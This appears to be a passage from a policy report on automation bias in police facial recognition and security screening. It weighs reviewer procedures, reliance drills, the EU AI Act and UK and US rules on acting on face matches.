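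Shuffling the candidates makes sense when the list is short. It discards useful information, because a good algorithm usually puts the right person at the top, but the order hardly matters if a reviewer can look at everyone. At 30 seconds each, eight candidates take four minutes. Two hundred would take 100 minutes, and the reviewer might be too tired to notice the right face when she reached it.

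Hiding scores also has a drawback. In the passport-style experiments by Mueller and colleagues, people who saw a score were less inclined to answer "match" than people who saw only a yes/no answer. Delaying the score would keep some of that benefit while ensuring that people first compare the faces alone.

The case for withholding background details is stronger. A suspect's criminal record has no bearing on whether his face matches the photograph, so the reviewer loses nothing by not seeing it. Stewart and Kukucka cite a study in which even DNA analysts interpreted the same mixture differently when they knew that one suspect had accepted a plea bargain. But only the person who compares the faces should be kept from such details. The investigator who decides on an arrest needs to know about evidence such as an alibi, a missing scar or an address 300 miles away. If the same officer does both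 jobs, as may happen in a small force, someone else would have to make the comparison.

They also suggest adding faces of people who couldn't have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had already died. Without these faces, a candidate list is "a multiple-choice test with no wrong answer", a phrase they borrow. If a list contains one real candidate and five dead men, a reviewer who guesses will pick a dead man five times out of six, and the force would then learn that she was guessing. However, someone has to find suitable faces for each list.

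Hiding scores and shuffling the candidates should work even against an opponent who knows about these measures, because a forged score or rank can't influence a reviewer who never sees it, but neither measure protects against an altered photograph. Withholding a criminal record stops a false record from swaying the comparison, but the record could still influence the investigator later.

### Explanations

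The evidence that explanations reduce overreliance is poor, even though a reviewer who knows why the algorithm gave an answer would seem better able to spot a bad one. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites a meta-analysis in which people made decisions about equally well whether or not the AI's advice came with an explanation.

In a more recent trial, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. The explanations may just have made people follow the AI more often, which raises accuracy as long as the AI is usually right.

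Some explanations help people accept correct advice but make them worse at rejecting wrong advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people adopted more correct advice when explanations included examples than when they only highlighted important features. But they also rejected wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation, by between 1% and 25%. That may be acceptable for someone choosing a film, but it would be bad for a border guard, because attackers can deliberately cause the errors she has become worse at catching.

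Explanations also take time to read, and they offer no protection against an attacker who can write convincing ones.

Benk and Miller tried a more radical design that gave people tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Participants' standard of evidence stayed close to that of people without AI, but they took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for people given only a recommendation. Accuracy did not improve significantly. An analyst with 300 alerts to review would apply a more stable standard of evidence but, at those speeds, would need about an hour and a half longer.

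### Showing how confident the algorithm is

Displaying an algorithm's confidence adds almost no time, but it helps only if the algorithm is less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls this metacognitive sensitivity and shows mathematically that it can matter more than accuracy.

If an algorithm is right 95% of the time and always looks equally confident, a person who can't tell its errors from its correct answers does best to accept everything, and gets 95 of 100 cases right. Another algorithm might be right only 92% of the time but report low confidence in ten of the 100 cases, seven of which are errors. If the person decides those ten and gets eight right, and accepts the other 90, of which 89 are right, the total is 97. The less accurate algorithm gives the better result because it directs the person's attention to the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

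This depends on people knowing when to take over. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that people who disagreed with an AI adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The analysis covered only 27 people and wasn't planned in advance, but the pattern resembles what Hua and colleagues found with faces. An attacker would therefore prefer blurred or partly covered images, which leave staff unsure of their own judgment.

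Showing operators a confidence score could make a successful attack worse, because an image designed to produce a false match may also score highly and give the operator an extra reason to accept it. If an attack is plausible, some high-confidence cases also need checking. A random sample is better than a fixed rule because the attacker can't predict which cases will be checked.

### Training, rewards and skilled reviewers

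Stewart and Kukucka write that research on courses in comparing faces has found small and inconsistent benefits, and that many users get no training. They cite a 2023 US government report, which found that only 5% of FBI agents who used face recognition had completed a course, and that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Training can still teach investigators in five minutes that a match is not evidence, and everyone who uses face searches should learn this. But knowing the rule doesn't make a false match look less convincing. People also need to find out when they were wrong, and police reviewers seldom do because few forces record what happened after each match.

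Some overreliance is a sensible response to how people's work is organised. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a simple model to show that someone may rationally defer to an AI that is less accurate than they are, because working out the answer takes effort. Suppose an algorithm is right 90% of the time, and an officer who spends 20 minutes on a case is right 95% of the time. Her checking produces one more right answer in every 20 cases, or one for every six hours and 40 minutes she spends. Preventing a wrongful arrest is worth far more than that time, but the officer has to do the work, while the person wrongly arrested bears the harm of a mistake.

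The paper proposes a bonus for people who decide independently. In policing, this could reward officers for overruling the algorithm needlessly, which would help an attacker who wants them to ignore it. It would probably be better to give officers time to check the algorithm's output and credit for recording the check, even when it ends a promising lead.

Choosing better reviewers is more promising than training everyone. Skill at comparing faces varies widely, even among passport officers, so a police force could test its staff and give the work to those who score best. This costs little beyond the tests, but a few good reviewers can quickly end up with more cases than they can handle.

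Expertise doesn't guarantee that people will reject wrong advice from an AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and online workers answered questions about tutoring with an AI's help. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without an explanation, the tutors were wrong about 66% of the time and the online workers about 76%. These figures overstate the AI's influence because some participants would have been wrong anyway.

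If Anna became skilled enough to initially judge all ten of the pairs that the algorithm gets wrong correctly, but her resistance stayed at 0.25, her final answer would be right on an average of 2.5 pairs instead of two. A force should therefore test how reviewers respond to wrong output, as well as how well they compare faces on their own. Knowing about the tests would help an attacker little, unless the force tests only one kind of error.

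### A second person who hasn't seen the answer

The best-supported remedy is to keep human and algorithmic judgements separate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case independently. Their answer stands if they agree; otherwise, a second person who also hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

The researchers compared separate judgements with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. Separate judgements did better in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

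People who got advice were too attached to their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, while the independent tie-breaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, people with advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, while the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People and AI systems apparently tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

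For a simple estimate, let *p* be each person's accuracy and *q* the algorithm's, and assume that their errors are unrelated. The procedure reaches the right answer with probability

*p* × *q* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *p* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *p*

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the algorithm are both right. The second covers cases in which only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees with them, and the third covers cases in which only the algorithm is right and the tie-breaker agrees with it. If Anna and a colleague are each right 80% of the time and the algorithm 90%, the result is 92.8%. That is higher than Anna with advice (89%) or the algorithm alone (90%), and the colleague is needed in 26 of every 100 cases.

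If an attacker makes the algorithm fail every time, *q* is zero and both people have to be right, which happens 64% of the time. That is better than Anna's 20%, but worse than Ben's 70% and the 80% either would achieve alone. In the researchers' data, too, separate judgements did about 12 points worse than advice when the AI was wrong. A force that expects attacks could require both people to review any case with serious consequences, even when the first person agrees with the algorithm.

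The researchers calculated these results by combining judgements people had already made, so nobody tried the procedure at work. None of the tasks was a security check, although some participants were experienced doctors. The second review also adds a lot of work, as it was needed in between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. The tie-breaker has to be reasonably good at the task too. When people could barely tell real hotel reviews from fake ones, AI advice with certain explanations did better than the tie-breaking procedure.

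The procedure would suit passport control or baggage screening, where a person can judge the same case as the software. For a database search, a force could at least stop telling the second reviewer what the first one decided. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this kind of blind check. It takes hardly any more work than the second check that British police already do, and an attacker who knows about it still has to fool two people separately.

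### Planted threats and planted mistakes

The stored pictures of weapons that many airports insert into X-ray images of real bags also test screeners, because the machine shows them afterwards whether they found the threat. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that this gives screeners feedback they would otherwise almost never get, and produces a score for each screener. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose score is too low to retrain and pass a test before they can return to work.

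A planted image is useful only if it looks real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners at a European airport rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for loose items in a tray and 8% for bags.

Screeners at that airport found 88% of the planted threats. If they had caught every unrealistic one, they would have found only about 82% of the rest. The true gap is probably smaller, but a screener could score well partly by learning what a fake looks like. An informed smuggler could also choose an object unlike anything in the stored collection, so airports need to keep adding to it.

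The study measured realism, so it can't show whether planted threats make screeners better at finding real ones. An ordinary score also doesn't measure overreliance on detection software. If the software marks a planted gun, a screener can find it just by following the software. To test for errors of omission, the airport would have to plant some threats and stop the software from marking them.

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations secretly add mistakes to AI advice to see whether staff reject them, much as companies send their own employees fake scam emails. Staff who miss a mistake would get a warning at first, and a course if they keep missing them. Hunter and colleagues did not run a trial, so it is unknown whether the drills reduce overreliance.

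Drills would at least let a force measure how often its staff catch false matches. If 25 reviewers each faced two planted false matches, the force would have 50 results. If the reviewers caught 25% of them, the margin of error for the group would be about 12 percentage points, assuming that the planted errors resembled real ones. Two results per person would still be too few to judge any one reviewer.

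The main danger of a drill with planted mistakes is that someone acts on one before the organisers can stop them. A false candidate in a face search is fairly safe if a supervisor can intervene before an arrest. A false alert on the street would send officers after a real person, so that drill would need a volunteer who agreed to be stopped. Hunter and colleagues think that some settings, such as the control of nuclear weapons, are too dangerous for drills outside a training room. They also warn that staff may become anxious or start rejecting good advice, and recommend a debriefing after each drill.

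An attacker who knows that a force runs drills with planted errors can't easily tell which errors its reviewers have learned to catch. But he may benefit if reviewers dismiss a strange result as another test instead of reporting it. Forces should ask staff to report every suspected error, even if they think it is a drill. They also need to protect the software that plants the errors, because an attacker who took control of it could show staff false results whenever he liked.

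## Rules that limit reliance and whether they are followed

A police force can choose whether to run drills or hide scores from its reviewers. Laws, court settlements and written policies give it less choice about what its officers may do with a match. Most of these rules make one or more of five demands:

- officers must not act on a match alone;
- a person must review the algorithm's output;
- that person must have suitable training;
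- the force must keep records of its searches;
- the prosecution must tell the defence that police used the algorithm.

Disclosure to the defence usually comes too late to prevent the arrest, but it involves someone with a strong reason to find any mistake. Prosecutors dropped the case against Jalil Richardson only after his lawyer gave them his timesheets.

### Rules against acting on a match alone

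Detroit has one of the stricter American rules on police use of face recognition. Police there wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face match, and the city settled his lawsuit in 2024. Under the settlement, as Eurasia Review describes it, detectives may not base a photo line-up on a match alone, or seek an arrest warrant with only a match and the line-up identification that followed from it. They must document reliable, independent evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

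The evidence against Robert Dillon was a face match and a restaurant manager's identification, which would not have been enough for a warrant under that rule. A supervisor can also check whether a detective has followed the rule, because it applies at a step that produces paperwork. But it covers only one city's police.

Some states have passed laws limiting how police use facial recognition. Washington's 2020 law bars police from using a face match as the sole basis for probable cause. It also requires human review of important decisions, training for users, and disclosure to defendants before trial. Maryland adopted similar rules on probable cause and disclosure in 2024. In 2021, police in Oklahoma had arrested Kimberlee Williams on a Maryland warrant after a false match, and her lawyers say she spent six months in jail.

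The word "sole" can weaken such a law. An investigator who has a match and a witness's identification can say that the match wasn't the sole basis, even if the witness only saw the suspect's photograph because of the match. Detroit's settlement closes this gap with explicit rules on line-ups.

Under police policy in Western Australia, a live facial recognition alert alone gives an officer no grounds to arrest anyone or use any other police power. The officer can still walk over, compare the person with the photograph and ask for a name. The force reported 79 arrests in the first three months of its trial, so the system is evidently still useful under this rule.

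A London case shows why it matters what officers may do at that point. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's live system matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist photograph of his brother. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*, officers questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Looking at the photograph again might not have helped, because brothers often look alike. Under the Australian rule, officers could have talked to him but would have needed something besides the alert to use their powers.

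### What the EU requires of human review

The EU's AI Act classes systems that identify people remotely by their faces as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight, requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output correctly, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article defines.

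*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of the Act's explicit mention of automation bias. The Act's call for awareness of the bias is a modest requirement. Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, so an officer who knows about it could still accept a false match. This part of the Act also addresses the company that supplies the system, which does not control how many alerts an officer must handle in a shift.

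Article 14 has a more concrete rule for remote biometric identification. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

How much the second person helps depends on what "separately" means. If each reviewer accepts 10% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept only 1%. If the second reviewer instead knows the first one's answer and accepts 60% of the false matches that the first accepted, 6% get through. If the second reviewer always agrees, 10% get through. The article doesn't explicitly require that the second person not know what the first decided, although that would be the safest reading.

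The rule also has an exception for the organisations it would affect most. The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A government can therefore exempt its police from the check, but only through a law.

### Searches after the event

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people who have the authority and support to do it. The organisations must also normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

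For retrospective searches, the article bars police from using the system's output as the sole basis for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person. Police must record each search in the relevant police file and send annual reports to the regulators. Each search must also be linked to a crime, the threat of one, criminal proceedings or a missing person.

When police use such a system to find a particular suspect or convicted person, they need permission from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to review by a court. They must ask beforehand or within 48 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop using the system and delete the data.

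This permission is not needed for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. That exception seems to cover a detective who has a still from a shop's camera but no name for the person in it, which is how most of the known wrongful arrests began. The main protection in those cases is the ban on acting "solely" on the software's output, which has the same weakness as the American laws. If an officer glances at the two photographs and agrees with the software, a lawyer can argue that the decision was not based solely on the output.

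Police need authorisation from a court or an independent authority each time they use live recognition in public places, according to the European Commission's *Recital 35*. The Act's limits on live recognition have applied since February 2025, but most of the duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply.

### When the European duties apply

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* identifies this law as Regulation 2026/1744, in force since 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* and FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) give the following new dates.

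| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems in fields such as biometrics and migration | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' systems that qualify for the grace period | August 2030 |
| AI in certain large EU databases | 31 December 2030 |

The grace period covers systems already on the market when the duties begin, so a police force that has a face search system in 2027 may not have to meet the two-person rule until August 2030. By then the force will probably have replaced the algorithm at least once, and a substantial redesign could end the grace period early.

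### What Britain plans

Britain has no law specifically about police use of facial recognition. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) describes a patchwork of common law, data protection, equality and human rights rules. It gives the example of a resident of Croydon, in south London, who would have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local policies to understand the basis for the cameras on the high street.

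The government received 13,845 submissions, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*. It responded on 4 November 2026 with the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), which promised a statute and a new independent oversight body. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that there will be a legal code of practice and mandatory independent testing for bias. In extreme cases, the oversight body could seek a court injunction to stop a police force from using the technology.

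Computer Weekly's *Civil society* reports that these plans belong to the Police Reform Bill and that 12 campaign groups want a court or independent authority to approve each live deployment. The government had not put the bill before Parliament by 17 November. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the plans in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but asks which safeguards will be in the statute and which only in the code, and whether the new body will have enough money. Big Brother Watch complains that codes of practice offer "little legal accountability if breached".

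Both sides of this argument have focused on when police may use the cameras and who supervises them. None of the consultation's 17 questions was about what evidence an officer should have before arresting someone after a match, and the November announcement doesn't mention it. The code of practice could still cover this. If it doesn't, Britain could have strict rules about where police may put cameras but only guidance about what happens when a match is wrong.

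### Officials must decide for themselves

An older legal principle limits overreliance in Britain, at least in theory. When a statute gives an official the power to make a decision, that official must actually make it. An official who follows a policy without considering the individual case has unlawfully "fettered" their discretion. Officials also can't hand the decision to an outsider unless the statute allows it.

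Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) argue in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that officials may fetter their discretion by deferring to software their own department built, or improperly delegate it by deferring to an outside company's software. In their view, uncritical reliance on an algorithm "probably" breaks the rules against both.

Suppose an officer arrests everyone whose face match scores above 0.8. The officer signs the paperwork, but whoever set the threshold, possibly an engineer at a software company, really made the decision. An officer who also considers the suspect's address and alibi has made a decision, even if it turns out to be wrong.

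The principle allows taking an algorithm's advice, just as it allows taking a fingerprint examiner's, but it is hard to prove that someone followed the advice without thinking. Officers who follow the computer without question rarely write that down, and they can still say afterwards that the match looked convincing. Zerilli and colleagues also found that legal concerns about automation bias had not become a major issue in any of the six other countries they examined, though they expected more lawsuits over public-sector algorithms.

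They also recommend that if software is much better than people at part of a task, organisations should effectively stop people from interfering with that part. This seems to contradict Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can always override the system. Both can be right if a force divides the work sensibly. People probably shouldn't reorder a search of 19 million photographs by hand, but an officer must be free to ignore the top match.

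### What it means to call a match a lead

The most common rule in policing is that a match is a lead, not evidence. The rule makes more sense as a limit on what police may do than as a literal statement about evidence. Police can use a match to decide whom to investigate, but not whom to arrest. A good match is still evidence in the ordinary sense, because it makes it more likely that the person committed the crime, and it would make no sense to investigate them otherwise.

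The reason for this limit is that a match may leave a lot of doubt which other evidence can quickly remove. The effect of a new piece of evidence on the odds of guilt is

odds after = odds before × (chance of seeing the evidence if guilty ÷ chance of seeing it if innocent)

Suppose a match is equally likely to be right or wrong, so the odds are 1 to 1. The police then find that the suspect's phone was near the shop at the time of the theft. If this would be true of 90% of guilty suspects and 1% of innocent ones, the odds that the match is right rise to 90 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the phone was 300 miles away, the odds fall to about 1 to 10. One phone record therefore changes the odds much more than a second look at the photographs, which mostly repeats what the algorithm has already measured.

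Investigators who are told only that a match is a lead have not been instructed to look for the phone record. An officer may agree that the match is only a lead, show the photograph to a witness, and sincerely believe that this corroborated the match.

### Why a line-up adds so little

In a passage that Reason quotes from its lawsuit for Dillon, the ACLU argues that a photo line-up is not a proper check against a false match. An innocent person whom the software returns will resemble the offender, because the software is designed to find similar faces. Police then fill the rest of the line-up with people who look like the suspect, rather than like the offender. The innocent suspect can therefore easily be the person in the line-up who looks most like the offender, and a witness who honestly looks for the closest face will pick him.

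Suppose a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time, but might pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time if police had found him in some way unrelated to his looks. By the same formula, an identification raises even odds of guilt to 6 to 1, or about 86%. But if a face search chose the innocent suspect because he resembled the offender, the witness might pick him 40% of the time. An identification then raises the odds only to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

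A second witness's identification adds less than it seems to, because both witnesses see the same lookalike. With these figures, two identifications raise the probability to 69% after a face search, compared with 97% for a suspect found another way. The percentages are invented, and witnesses who had spent half an hour with the offender, like the two in Richardson's case, should do better. But an officer who gives a line-up identification the same weight after a face search as after any other lead will overrate it.

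A line-up can still help, because a witness may remember a scar or a missing tooth that the camera didn't catch and reject the lookalike. The problem is older than facial recognition, since it also arises when someone phones the police because a neighbour looks like the man on a wanted poster. A face search makes it worse because it can pick the best lookalike from millions of people, most of whom live nowhere near the crime.

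Police could reduce the problem by choosing other faces for the lineup that look like the offender in the footage, so that an innocent suspect would stand out less. But a real offender would also be harder to pick out, and the lineup still wouldn't show that anyone was at the scene.

### Taking the match out of the file

The opinion piece in Eurasia Review proposes a test that police anywhere could use, in which they remove the algorithm's suggested name from the case file and ask what reliable evidence still connects the person with the offence.

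In Dillon's case, removing the match also removes the manager's identification, since she saw his photograph only because of the match. Nothing else in the ACLU's description of the case links him to the restaurant. The same happens in the case of the Florida supermarket manager whose photographs a sex offender had used. The test also protects against someone who deliberately copies that trick, because the detective has to look for evidence of who controlled the account.

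A better version of this test is to ask whether the evidence would probably have looked the same if the match had been wrong. A phone record would probably have looked different, but a line-up might well have looked the same. If "remove the match" meant removing everything police found as a result of it, a face search could never lead to an arrest. Police usually find the suspect's phone records, for example, only because the match gave them a name to look up.

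It also isn't clear how much evidence must remain without the match. If the remaining evidence has to justify an arrest by itself, police would have to ignore a match even when adding it to an already strong case could reasonably justify the arrest. If almost any evidence is enough, an officer can meet the requirement by noting that the suspect lives in the right city and owns a dark jacket. Detroit's rule lies between these extremes because it requires independent, reliable evidence but lets a supervisor and a judge decide how much is enough.

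The test is also weak because it covers only evidence that links the person to the crime, so an officer could find a real link and still ignore a good alibi. The opinion piece separately says that police should investigate a credible alibi or a conflicting description before an arrest. An investigator should therefore write down the evidence against the match as well as the evidence for it. The investigator in Dillon's case left most of the contrary evidence out of his warrant application, according to the ACLU.

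Live facial recognition needs a different test. If officers stop a man because the cameras matched him to someone wanted on a valid warrant, there is already a case against the wanted person. The officers only need to know whether this is him, so the test should be whether something other than his face, such as a driving licence or a fingerprint, identifies him.

### The case for leaving the rules alone

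Police forces say leads from face searches solve serious crimes, and the existing rules are good enough if officers follow them. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the Florida database, calls the failure to investigate independently "a people problem", according to Biometric Update. American police need probable cause for an arrest, and British police need reasonable grounds, whether or not they have used an algorithm. On this view, the officers who made the wrongful arrests broke existing rules, and new rules would mainly slow down officers who were already careful.

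The Metropolitan Police attributed 962 arrests in a year to live facial recognition, more than a quarter of them linked to violence against women and girls. Retrospective searches led to 127 arrests after the riots of summer 2024. Requiring a second piece of evidence before an arrest can also put people at risk, because the suspect may attack somebody while police look for it.

However, the arrest figures are less informative than they seem. Suffolk police reported four arrests from three live operations in August 2026, but two came during a deployment in which the system raised no alerts. The Home Office reports a 10.5% fall in crime in the part of Croydon with fixed police cameras, but doesn't say how crime changed in similar places without them.

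A more serious problem for this argument is that it depends on officers following the rules. The sheriff in Jacksonville endorsed the rule, yet his office arrested Richardson after a match and two line-ups. Biometric Update writes that a match can't be probable cause by law without corroboration, but it names no statute. The people applying the law in Jacksonville apparently thought the line-ups were corroboration. So even a force that believes it is following the rule can jail an innocent man, and a clearer rule about line-ups would have helped.

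The police are right that another general reminder would achieve little. Rules seem more likely to work if they apply at a specific step and someone checks then that they were followed, as happens in Detroit when a detective asks for a warrant. Zerilli and colleagues report that making people accountable for their decisions seems to counteract some automation bias.

### When review becomes a formality

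A human review is a formality if the reviewer would have approved any output. This is hard to tell from outside, because neither a low rejection rate nor a signature shows whether the reviewer would have rejected a bad output.

The evidence on compliance is mostly about paperwork. Gaps in audits and training in England and Wales make it likely that some reviews are formalities. They don't establish how many, because a reviewer in a force with poor records may still compare faces carefully.

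*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly check whether the screen has the override button that Article 14 requires, but would need something like a reliance drill to find out whether anyone would press it. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements for human involvement, and they face the same difficulty.

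Working conditions can also show that a review is only a formality. If a reviewer has 20 seconds per case, sees only the two photographs the algorithm compared, and has to justify every rejection to a supervisor but never an approval, the force has made it very hard to reject a match. Article 26 requires that reviewers have authority and support as well as training. A regulator would learn more by asking how long reviewers get per case and what happens when they reject a match than by asking for their training certificates.

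### Who is liable

When review fails, everyone involved can blame someone else. The company can say its software only suggests candidates, and the agency that ran the search can say it only passed on a lead. The investigator can point to the judge who signed the warrant, and the arresting officer can point to the investigator.

A British claim may test some of these rules. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, after a retrospective search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. They handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours. He is claiming damages from Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, and Hampshire Constabulary, which arrested him.

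Thames Valley Police says its officers made their own visual assessment before the arrest, but it has also acknowledged to Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology may have contributed. If the officers did make their own assessment, they didn't leave the decision to a machine, but they are also responsible for the mistake. A court would then have to decide whether the match and the officers' own comparison of the photographs gave them reasonable grounds for the arrest. If a reasonable officer could have made the same mistake, Choudhury might lose even though he was innocent and the software was wrong.

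When police rely on human review to catch false matches, mistakes become more understandable as the software gets better at finding lookalikes, so it may be harder to hold officers responsible for them. A rule that requires independent evidence avoids this problem, because a court can ask whether the officer had any without deciding how alike two faces look.

In the United States, a judge's signature on a warrant gives an investigator considerable protection, but less if the investigator misled the judge by leaving out important facts. The ACLU's claim about omissions is therefore very important to Dillon's lawsuit. This limit on protection also gives investigators a practical reason to record contrary evidence and show it to the judge.

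The AI Act places duties on both the company that supplies a system and the organisation that uses it. A company whose screen displays "93% match" in a way that encourages officers to read it as a probability may have failed to help them interpret the output correctly, as Article 14 requires. A police force that lets untrained staff use the system may have breached Article 26. Both could be at fault for the same arrest, and each would have an interest in blaming the other.
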